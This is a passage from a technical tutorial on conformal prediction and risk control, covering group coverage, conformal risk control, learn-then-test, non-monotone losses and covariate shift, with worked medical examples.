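The new patient is exchangeable with the others, so every term has the same expected value, which must therefore be zero. This is the coverage equation above. In practice, a faster algorithm finds the cut-off without refitting the model for every possible answer.

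With $d$ coefficients, the fitted threshold typically passes exactly through up to $d$ of the scores. These count as covered, which pushes coverage above the target. For independent draws and scores without ties, coverage in a group $G$ is therefore between

$$1-\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad 1-\alpha + \frac{d}{(n+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)},$$

where $d$ is the number of groups. The lower bound also holds with ties. Suppose there are 20 groups, one of which contains a tenth of the patients. With 10,000 calibration examples and an error level of 0.1, that group's coverage is between 90% and 92%. With 1,000 examples, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer excludes very large sets. A randomised version has exactly 90% coverage in each group. If $d$ reaches $n+1$, the regression can pass through every score, including any trial score, and the set contains every answer.

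Gibbs and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Christopher Jung and others, which fits the same regression without the new patient. In simulations, the earlier method's coverage was noticeably too low even with 20 calibration examples per coefficient. Because the regression is fitted to the calibration scores, it fits them better than it fits a new score. This bias grows with the number of coefficients. Ordinary conformal prediction corrects the same bias for a single threshold by replacing $n$ with $n+1$.

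The guarantee covers only the chosen groups and doesn't automatically extend to their intersections. Suppose children who had surgery, children who didn't, adults who did and adults who didn't each make up a quarter of the patients. Coverage could be 80% for children who had surgery and adults who didn't, and 100% for the other two groups. Coverage would still be 90% for children overall, for surgical patients overall and for the entire population. Guaranteeing coverage for children who had surgery requires another term in $g$.

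The weights can also describe changes in the population, not just groups. For any non-negative $f$ in the class, the method guarantees coverage in a population where the frequency of each patient record $x$ is multiplied by a factor proportional to $f(x)$. For example, a class of weights that vary linearly with age guarantees coverage in a range of older and younger populations. Gibbs and colleagues tested this on simulated data with five bell-shaped weights, each concentrated on a different part of the input range. Their method had the intended 90% coverage under the original distribution and the two reweightings they checked. Split conformal prediction, which uses a constant interval width, achieved it only under the original distribution.

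For infinitely rich classes, the method needs a penalty that keeps $g$ smooth, and coverage is then no longer exact. Users can estimate the remaining error for each reweighting from the fitted function, and might learn, for instance, that coverage in some small region will be 84% instead of 90%. In the simulations, these estimates matched the actual coverage. A weaker penalty brings coverage closer to the target, but the threshold then follows individual scores more closely. With no penalty at all, this makes the sets infinite.

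The size of the sets in practice is less clear. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the official implementation and found its sets significantly larger than optimal, which the paper attributes partly to the stronger guarantee. The paper proposes a competing method, but its finding is consistent with the theory. Someone who needs coverage for only two or three groups has little reason to choose a rich class.

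### Local weighting

A hospital can give more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one, instead of defining groups. It picks a kernel, a function that decreases with distance, and computes the weighted 90th percentile of their scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how these weights give an approximate, locally smoothed form of conditional coverage. If the kernel's centre is fixed, the guarantee applies to a patient drawn at random from the neighbourhood, with those closer to the centre more likely to be chosen. This coverage is an average over similar patients, so it can be lower for a particular patient.

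Centring the kernel on the new patient always gives that patient the largest weight, so the patient is no longer exchangeable with the others in the required sense. One solution is to draw the centre at random from near the new patient. Given the centre, the new patient is then a random draw from the centre's neighbourhood, as the guarantee requires.

A narrow kernel makes the coverage average more local but leaves fewer patients to calibrate on. The method also gives weight to the new patient's unknown score, which it treats as infinite. If that weight is more than a share $\alpha$ of the total, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible output. With equal weights, avoiding this requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples. In high dimensions most records have few close neighbours, so the kernel must be wide to avoid infinite thresholds, but a very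 wide kernel gives essentially the same results as ordinary conformal prediction.

A good score reduces the need for local weights. Coverage at an input depends on how far the threshold used is from the ideal threshold for that input. In the hospital-stay example, complicated patients had low coverage because the pooled threshold was below their ideal threshold. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) uses a decomposition of conditional miscoverage to design weights that bring the two thresholds closer together. Some scores, including conformalized quantile regression, are designed so that the ideal threshold would be the same for every input if the underlying model were exactly right. With these scores, a single threshold suffices only to the extent that the model is accurate.

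### Measuring coverage within groups

A hospital can check marginal coverage by counting misses on fresh test cases. It can't check test-conditional coverage the same way, because it sees each record at most once and the answer is either in the set or not. In practice, it can instead measure coverage within groups of test cases, defined by age, true disease or the size of the prediction set. Grouping by size exposed the weakness of strongly penalised scores on ImageNet.

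Group estimates are noisy, though. With 100 test patients in a group and true coverage of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Searching for the worst group makes this noise more misleading. If a hospital checks 50 separate groups of 100 patients, all with true coverage of exactly 90%, the lowest estimate will typically be about 83%. Retesting that group on new patients would show whether the shortfall is real.

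## Controlling other kinds of error: conformal risk control and learn-then-test

Coverage treats every prediction set as either right or wrong, which suits a list of diseases better than the outline of a tumour. Suppose a program marks the pixels in colon images that belong to a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The true answer is a set of perhaps 5,000 pixels, and a marked region that leaves out one of them counts as a miss, just like a region that leaves out the whole polyp. To reach 90% coverage, the program would have to mark every polyp pixel in 90% of the images, and it would also mark a lot of healthy tissue. A doctor is more likely to care about the share of the polyp that the program misses.

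That share is a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The expected loss is the risk. Coverage is the special case where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. In the polyp example, the model gives each pixel a probability, and the program marks every pixel whose probability is at least $1-\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ marks more pixels, so the share missed can only fall or stay the same. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the share missed in calibration image $i$. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

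$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 is the largest loss the new image could have. If no setting passes, the method uses the most cautious one, which here marks every pixel.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the total loss may be at most 9, an average of 9/99, or 9.1%. Suppose three settings, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, have total losses of 12.3, 9.6 and 7.1. The method picks 0.7, even though the average loss at 0.6 is 9.7%, which is below 10%. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that $n$ is above $1/\alpha - 1$, essentially the same minimum as for ordinary conformal prediction.

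If the images are exchangeable, the chosen setting $\hat\lambda$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha.$$

The proof imagines that we also know the loss of the new image. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The new loss is never more than 1, so any setting that passes the real test also passes this imaginary one, and $\hat\lambda$ is at least $\lambda^*$. A larger setting never has a larger loss, so the new image's loss at $\hat\lambda$ is at most its loss at $\lambda^*$. Finally, $\lambda^*$ doesn't depend on the order of the images. Given the whole collection, the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, and its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is their average, which is at most $\alpha$. (The proof also needs a most cautious setting with a loss of at most $\alpha$ on every image, and loss curves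 that are continuous from the right.)

For ordinary coverage, $\lambda$ is the threshold, and $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the true answer's score exceeds $\lambda$ and 0 otherwise. The rule is then the same as in split conformal prediction, which counts the new case as a miss in advance.

For independent draws and non-negative losses that don't jump at predictable places, the expected loss is also at least $\alpha - 2/(n+1)$, or 8% in the example with 99 images. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method for controlling the expected loss in this setting. With a large calibration set and losses of this kind, there is little room for improvement because the expected loss is already close to $\alpha$.

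Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,781 polyp images, using 1,000 for calibration and the rest for testing. With a target of 10%, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. They also tested it on question answering, with a loss that falls as the word overlap between the best answer in the set and a correct answer rises. "Honolulu" gets partial credit when the reference is "Honolulu, Hawaii". With a target of 0.3, the average loss was 0.2996.

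The average loss can be low even when the program does badly on some images. If it finds nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth completely, it has missed 10% on average. To limit such failures, a hospital can instead set the loss to 1 when the program misses more than, say, half of a polyp, and to 0 otherwise. This loss also never rises with $\lambda$, so the same method can keep these failures to 5% of images. To control several losses at once, the hospital computes $\hat\lambda$ for each and uses the largest.

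### Risk-controlling prediction sets

Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. If the results of the 1,000 splits were roughly normally distributed, the share missed was above 10% in about 45% of them, though some of that variation came from the test images. A hospital that calibrates once may want more assurance about the setting it will use.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, provide it. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the risk of a fixed setting. They require

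$$\mathbb{P}\{R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\} \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. This is the guarantee behind the stricter threshold for calibration-conditional coverage, extended to other losses.

Their method computes an upper confidence bound for the risk at each $\lambda$, a number that is at least the true risk with probability $1-\delta$. It then chooses the smallest $\lambda$ such that the bound is below $\alpha$ there and at every larger setting. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to fall below its expected value. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set, the bound is

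$$\hat R(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The overall probability of failure is at most $\delta$, even though the method looks at many settings and each bound could fail with probability $\delta$, because only one of the bounds matters. Suppose the risk falls continuously as $\lambda$ increases, and let $\lambda^*$ be the largest setting where it equals $\alpha$. If the chosen setting is too risky, it lies below $\lambda^*$, so the bound at $\lambda^*$ must have been below $\alpha$, the true risk there. This happens with probability at most $\delta$.

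Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the losses vary. Bates and colleagues use it as an illustration but recommend a bound by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

### Learn-then-test

Some losses don't fall steadily, and some systems have several parameters, so there is no single direction that is always more cautious. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, handle both cases by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test:

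1. List a finite number of settings $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. For each, take as the null hypothesis that its risk is above $\alpha$.
2. Compute a p-value for each setting from its average loss on the calibration set.
3. Reject null hypotheses with a procedure that makes even one false rejection with probability at most $\delta$.

Each rejection certifies a setting as safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting has a risk of at most $\alpha$.

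*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the procedure with the plain Hoeffding p-value,

$$p_j = \exp\{-2n\,(\alpha - \hat R_j)^2\} \quad \text{if } \hat R_j < \alpha, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\hat R_j$ is the average loss at setting $j$. Suppose $n$ is 1,000, $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, and there is only one setting to test. The p-value is at most 0.1 when

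$$\hat R \le 0.1 - \sqrt{\frac{\log 10}{2000}} \approx 0.1 - 0.034 = 0.066.$$

An observed risk of 6% is therefore enough to certify the setting, but 7% is not.

With many settings, some unsafe ones may look safe by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of settings. With 100 settings, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.001, which requires an observed risk of at most 0.041. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper p-value, which combines a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality with an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus. The table compares these choices for 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$.

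| Method | Highest average calibration loss allowed |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.099 |
| One setting, Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value | 0.082 |
| One setting, plain Hoeffding p-value | 0.066 |
| 100 settings, Bonferroni, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.068 |
| 100 settings, Bonferroni, plain Hoeffding | 0.041 |

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The user puts the settings in order, usually from the one most likely to be safe to the one least likely, without looking at the calibration data. The procedure tests each at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. Here is an example with five settings:

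| Order | Observed risk | Plain Hoeffding p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies the first three settings. Bonferroni would require p-values of at most 0.02 and certify only two. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because it can't certify any unsafe setting without first certifying the earliest unsafe one in the order, and the single test of that setting errs with probability at most $\delta$.

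The guarantee still holds with a bad order, but the data can be wasted. If the first setting fails its test, the procedure certifies nothing, even if all the others are safe. To make this less likely, the procedure can start from several points in the order and give each a share of $\delta$. When there are several parameters and no obvious order, the user can learn one from separate data.

The user may choose any of the certified settings, even by comparing their performance on the same calibration data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. A hospital, for example, could choose the one that marks the least healthy tissue. The procedure can also control several risks together by certifying a setting only if the p-value for each risk is small enough. If no setting passes, the procedure returns none, which can happen when the model cannot meet the target.

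### Corrupted contexts in language models

*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies learn-then-test to misleading material in a prompt. If a user gives a model worked examples with wrong labels, or a document with errors, the model may do worse than it would with the question alone.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a program can read a provisional answer after each one. Wynn and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that when the context contains misleading examples, these provisional answers are often better in the middle of the stack than at the end. Their system stops at the first layer where the probability of the leading answer reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches it, the system discards the context and answers from the question alone. The loss is the system's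 error with the context minus the model's error without it. For a right-or-wrong answer, this is 1 if the context did harm, −1 if it helped and 0 if it made no difference. The resulting risk rises and falls as $\lambda$ changes, so standard conformal risk control doesn't apply.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work replaced negative losses with zero, which ignores the benefit in cases where context helped. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale the loss to $(\ell + 1)/2$ and the target to $(\epsilon + 1)/2$, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable average harm. Controlling the rescaled risk at 0.525, for example, is equivalent to controlling the original risk at 0.05.

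Rescaling doubles the safety margin, because the loss is halved and the margin must then be converted back to the original scale. With 1,000 examples, one setting and $\delta = 0.1$, the plain Hoeffding margin is 0.068 instead of 0.034. To certify an average harm of at most 0.05, the context would then have to help slightly on average in the calibration data. Rescaling is therefore worthwhile only if helpful contexts are common.

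Negative losses were common in the experiments, which covered eight classification tasks with four Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a question-answering task with the older T5-Large. The measured risk stayed within the target in every task. At a target of 0.05, the system used on average 53% fewer layers on the classification tasks than it did when negative losses were set to zero. On the question-answering task, it discarded the context for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. Where it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without the passage was better for 71% of the questions.

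The guarantee covers average harm over the mixture of contexts in the calibration data. Help on some questions can therefore offset harm on others, and a rare but dangerous context could still cause harm every time it appears. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts. They tested short answers, and suggest that a threshold applied at every word may work less well for long ones.

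### When the loss rises and falls

The share of marked pixels that are healthy tissue is an example of a loss that doesn't fall steadily as the cut-off gets stricter. Suppose the program marks ten pixels, two of them wrongly, so the loss is 20%. A stricter cut-off might leave four pixels, including the same two wrong ones, for a loss of 50%. An even stricter one might leave a single correct pixel, for a loss of zero.

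The proof of conformal risk control fails for such losses because a more cautious setting may have a larger loss. The 2022 paper gives an extreme example. Suppose that at each of 1,000 settings the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently across settings and examples, and that one last setting always has zero loss. With 20 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, a setting passes if at most three of its 20 losses are 1. Each of the 1,000 settings passes with probability 0.13%, but the chance that at least one of them passes is 72%. When this happens, the method chooses a setting that passed by chance and has a real risk of 50%. The expected loss is therefore about 36%, well above the 20% target, and adding more settings moves it closer to 50%.

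One way to restore the guarantee is to replace each example's loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. The new loss never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, and it is never below the original, so controlling it also controls the original. However, a single high loss at a cautious setting raises the new loss at every less cautious setting, which can make the output far too conservative. Applying the same correction to the average loss curve is less conservative, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that this works in the limit of large samples.

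#### Stability

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces steady decline with stability, which means that adding or removing one example makes little difference to the loss. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the rule that selects a setting from $n$ examples, and $\mathcal{A}^*$ a reference rule that sees all $n+1$, including the new one. Neither rule may depend on the order of the examples. Write $D$ for all $n+1$ examples, $D_{-i}$ for the data without example $i$, and $\ell(Z_i; \lambda)$ for the loss on example $i$. The rule $\mathcal{A}$ is $\beta$-stable if

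$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \ell(Z_i; \mathcal{A}(D_{-i}))\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \ell(Z_i; \mathcal{A}^*(D))\Big] + \beta.$$

By the theorem, if the reference rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha - \beta$ on the new example, then the real rule has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$. The proof uses exchangeability. The expected loss on a left-out example $i$ is the same for every $i$, including the new example, so the left-hand side is the expected loss of the real rule on the new example. For the same reason, the first term on the right is the expected loss of the reference rule, which is at most $\alpha - \beta$. Adding $\beta$ gives the bound $\alpha$.

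If the loss falls steadily, conformal risk control is 0-stable relative to the rule that picks $\lambda^*$, and the theorem reduces to the earlier guarantee. For other losses, $\beta$ depends on the shape of the loss curve. If the individual losses change smoothly with the setting, and the average loss crosses $\alpha$ steeply and stays well away from $\alpha$ at every less cautious setting, then $\beta$ is of order $1/n$. If the curve approaches $\alpha$ in two distant places, a single example can move the chosen setting from one to the other.

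For a bounded loss with no other structure, Angelopoulos limits the choice to a grid of $m+1$ settings, the last of which always has zero loss. The rule picks the first setting whose average calibration loss is at most $\alpha$. For independent draws and any $\varepsilon > 0$, its risk satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha + \varepsilon + (m+1)\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chosen setting can have a risk above $\alpha + \varepsilon$ only if its average calibration loss is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens at any one setting with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so it happens at one or more of the $m+1$ settings with probability at most $(m+1)e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The loss is at most 1 when this happens, and the risk is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$ otherwise, so the expected loss is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon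 + (m+1)e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 examples and $m = 100$, this bound is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.072, where it is about $\alpha + 0.075$.

This worst case can be very pessimistic. Angelopoulos estimates $\beta$ by resampling the calibration data with replacement and measuring how much leaving out one example changes the loss. For the share of wrongly marked pixels in polyp images, with 500 calibration images, the estimate was 0.00007, so correcting for it made almost no difference. Learn-then-test was more conservative on the same task. For a loss from selective classification, where a model may decline to answer, the estimate was 0.006. Angelopoulos leaves a proof for the resampling step to future work, so subtracting the estimated $\beta$ from $\alpha$ is an approximate method without a proven guarantee.

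#### The price of a finer grid

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove a tighter bound that needs no estimate of stability. For independent draws, losses between 0 and 1, and $m$ settings, ordinary conformal risk control has an expected loss of at most $\alpha + D(m,n)$, where

$$D(m,n) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

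The last setting must have a risk of at most $\alpha$, but its loss may be higher in individual cases. With 100 settings, the excess $D$ is 0.056 for 1,000 examples, 0.018 for 10,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. Doubling the number of settings, $m$, at 1,000 examples raises $D$ only to 0.061, because $D$ depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. If the loss changes smoothly with the setting, a different bound applies that doesn't depend on $m$.

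Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the rate $\sqrt{\log m / n}$ is the best possible for this selection rule, because for some distributions the expected loss exceeds $\alpha$ by a constant multiple of this rate. Another rule could still do better. The coin-toss example shows the same balance between $m$ and $n$. With 100 calibration examples instead of 20, each bad setting has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, so 1,000 of them add almost no risk.

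A user can restore the exact guarantee by aiming for $\alpha - D(m,n)$, if the last setting's risk is also that low. With 1,000 examples, 100 settings and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average calibration loss can then be at most about 0.043. Learn-then-test with the same inequality and a Bonferroni correction allows 0.041, and with the sharper p-value it allows 0.068. So when the loss has no helpful structure, this guarantee about the average is no easier to meet than one that holds with 90% probability.

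Aldirawi and colleagues tested their correction on object detection, with a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target of 0.33. Over 3,000 random splits, these were the results:

| Method | Splits with test loss above the target | Average detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal risk control | 48% | 5.1 |
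| Each loss made to fall steadily | 2% | 12.6 |
| Target lowered by $D(m,n)$ | 1% | 8.7 |

The method aims only to keep the average loss on target, so the 48% isn't a failure. The lowered target gave much smaller sets than the other repair, but the theorem probably doesn't cover this experiment. Since $D(200, 2500)$ is about 0.037, the theorem's condition requires a risk of at most 0.293 at the last setting, where the measured risk was about 0.32. Aldirawi and colleagues say only that they have not established the condition.

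### Choosing a method

| Method | Loss | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | bounded, falls steadily in one parameter | exchangeable | expected loss at most $\alpha$ |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | falls steadily in one parameter | independent draws | risk at most $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ |
| Learn-then-test | any bounded loss, any number of parameters | independent draws | every certified setting has risk at most $\alpha$, with probability $1-\delta$ |
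| Target lowered by $D(m,n)$ | any bounded loss, finite grid | independent draws | expected loss at most $\alpha$, if the last setting is safe enough |
| Target lowered by an estimated $\beta$ | any loss with a stable selection rule | exchangeable | approximate |

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that conformal risk control, upper confidence bounds and learn-then-test all contain split conformal prediction as a special case, so the choice between them depends mainly on the loss and on how often the user recalibrates. If the loss falls steadily and the system recalibrates often on fresh data, conformal risk control is the least conservative option, because the losses from good and bad calibration sets average out. A hospital that calibrates only once has more reason to accept the stricter cut-off of a risk-controlling prediction set.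 Neither type of guarantee implies the other. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, a high-probability guarantee allows any loss for one calibration set in ten, so by itself it only guarantees an expected loss of at most 19%.

For losses that rise and fall, learn-then-test is the safest default, especially if the user can order the settings sensibly in advance. The stability correction suits cases where the loss curve is smooth and an approximate guarantee is enough. A later section describes conformal policy control, which deals with the losses of agents.

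All of these methods require the user to fix $\alpha$ before seeing the results, but people often want to know what they would give up under a stricter target before choosing one. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) gives a method that lets them do this for losses that fall steadily. The method computes upper bounds on the risk that, with probability $1-\delta$, hold at once over a whole range of settings. A hospital can then compare missed polyp tissue with wrongly marked healthy tissue, pick a setting, and report the bound at that setting as its $\alpha$.

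## When deployment data differ from calibration data

The guarantees described so far require new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and deployment often breaks this condition. In the earlier hospital-stay example, the threshold was 0.97 days when 90% of the patients were routine. With that mix, the intervals contain the true stay for 97% of routine patients but only 24% of complicated ones, or about 90% overall.

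Suppose the hospital takes over a specialist clinic, and complicated cases now make up half its patients. Coverage falls to 61%. The program and the kinds of patients within each group haven't changed, and the intervals are as narrow as before, so the doctors can't tell from the output that coverage has fallen.

This is a covariate shift, one of three ways in which deployment data can differ from calibration data:

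| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs | the answers for a given input | more complicated patients arrive |
| Label shift | how common each answer is | the inputs for a given answer | one disease becomes more common |
| Changed relation | the answers for a given input | perhaps the inputs | the hospital starts sending patients home earlier |

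Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on what the input includes. If the patients' records don't show which cases are complicated, the takeover changes the relation between record and stay, and the remedy for covariate shift no longer applies.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed that remedy in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives each calibration score a weight $w(X_i)$, the ratio of the input's probability (or density) in deployment to its probability in calibration. For a new input $x$, calibration score $i$ gets the share

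$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1) + \dots + w(X_n) + w(x)},$$

and the remaining share, $w(x)$ divided by the same total, goes to the new patient's unknown score, which the method treats as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares up to and including it add up to at least $1-\alpha$. If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose complicated patients make up 20% of the calibration population and 60% of the new one. Their weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weight of routine patients is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Only the proportion matters, so weights of 6 and 1 give the same result. With five calibration patients, the shares are:

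| Score in days | Patient | Share without weights | Share if the new patient is routine | Share if the new patient is complicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | routine | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/16 |
| 0.4 | routine | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/16 |
| 0.7 | routine | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/16 |
| 0.9 | routine | 1/6 | 1/11 | 1/16 |
| 2.5 | complicated | 1/6 | 6/11 | 6/16 |
| infinite | the new patient | 1/6 | 1/11 | 6/16 |

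At an error level of 0.4, the shares must add up to at least 60%. Without weights, the first four scores are enough, and the threshold is 0.9 days. With weights, those four make up only 36% or 25% of the total, depending on the kind of patient, so the threshold rises to 2.5 days for both kinds. At an error level of 0.2, the shares must reach 80%, but all five calibration scores together make up only 10/16, or 62.5%, for a complicated patient, so that patient's interval would be infinite.

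This works because each patient's share in the table is the probability that they are the new one, if we know the six records but not which one is new. If all six patients came from one population, each probability would be 1/6. Under covariate shift, the new patient's record comes from the deployment population and the other five from the calibration population, so the probability that patient $i$ is the new one is proportional to $w(X_i)$. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the takeover example, with a large calibration set, the weights would raise the threshold from 0.97 to 3.2 days and restore 90% coverage.

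#### What the weights cost

The user has to know the ratio or estimate it, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from deployment, the weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$. This method requires inputs from deployment but not their labels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with a 90% target and 5,000 random splits. Ordinary split conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they made some inputs more common in the test set. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. The test was favourable because there were only five input variables and the artificial shift had exactly the form assumed by logistic regression, one of the two classifiers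 they used to estimate the weights. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave an input probability 1 of belonging to the test set, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99. With long medical records or free text, a good classifier may separate calibration data from deployment data almost perfectly and leave no usable weights.

The ratio is sometimes simple even when the records are complex. In another example from the paper, hospital A predicts outcomes for patients at hospital B. Hospital B won't share which of its patients have a sensitive attribute, but it does share how common the attribute is. If patients with the same attribute have similar records at both hospitals, the ratio depends only on how common the attribute is at each hospital.

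Even a known ratio can leave little effective data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(w(X_1) + \dots + w(X_n)\big)^2}{w(X_1)^2 + \dots + w(X_n)^2}.$$

The five patients in the table have an effective sample size of 2.5. If 10 of 1,000 calibration patients have weight 100 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size is about 39. In the airfoil experiment, the smaller effective sample size fully explained why coverage varied more between splits with weights than without. The method cannot handle patients of a kind that never occurs in the calibration population, because no calibration score can represent theirs.

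The weights also require a deployment distribution that doesn't depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses settings where it does, such as when an agent's choices determine the data it receives next.

#### Label shift and changed relations

For label shift, the weight is the answer's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the calibration data, such as how much more common appendicitis has become. The new patient's weight then depends on the candidate disease, so each candidate has its own threshold. The frequencies of nine diseases are easier to estimate than a ratio for whole patient records. A hospital that can't estimate them can calibrate a separate threshold for each disease, as described earlier. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this protects against every label shift, but the sets will be very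 large unless each label has many calibration cases.

Neither kind of weight corrects for a change in the relation between input and answer, or between input and score. Hu and Su (2026) report in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that, after calibration on language models answering alone, coverage fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw other agents agree on a wrong answer. Reweighting the questions does not help, because the questions had not changed.

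### Fixed weights and the total-variation bound

A user who doesn't know how the data have changed may still know which calibration cases to trust more, usually the recent ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) analyses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the user fixes without looking at the data. The new case has weight 1, and dividing each weight by the total gives shares $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n)$. These shares determine the threshold as before.

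Their bound uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let $Z$ be the sequence of all calibration examples followed by the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new example and example $i$ swapped. Then, for data with any joint distribution,

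$$\text{probability of a miss} \ \le\ \alpha + \tilde w_1\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^1) + \dots + \tilde w_n\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^n).$$

The proof swaps the new example into one of the $n+1$ positions, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the shares. A position is strange if its score is above the weighted threshold computed from all $n+1$ scores. The shares of the strange positions sum to at most $\alpha$. If the set misses the true answer, the position that received the new example is strange after the swap. This step requires the new example to weigh at least as much as any other. Swapping changes the probability that position $i$ is strange by at most $d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$, and averaging over positions gives the bound.

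For exchangeable data, every distance is zero, so fixed weights do not reduce coverage. But likelihood-ratio weights can reduce coverage if they assume a shift that did not occur.

For independent examples, $d_{\text{TV}}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example. Suppose each patient's distribution is within 0.0001 of the previous patient's. With 1,000 equally weighted patients, the bound on the loss of coverage is 10 percentage points. If each patient instead gets 0.99 times the weight of the next, the bound falls to 2 points. But these weights reduce the effective sample size to about 200 patients, however far back the records go. Sudden changes are harder to handle. With the same weights, the bound is 37 points if the distribution changed 100 patients ago and 5 points if it changed 300 patients ago.

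#### Why the bound is hard to evaluate

The distances in the bound depend on unknown distributions. The hospital sees only one sequence of patients, and the last patient's true answer is missing. A sharper version of the bound compares only the sequences of scores, which removes irrelevant differences between records, but computing a new patient's score still requires the true answer. A hospital with enough labelled new patients to estimate the distance could recalibrate on them instead.

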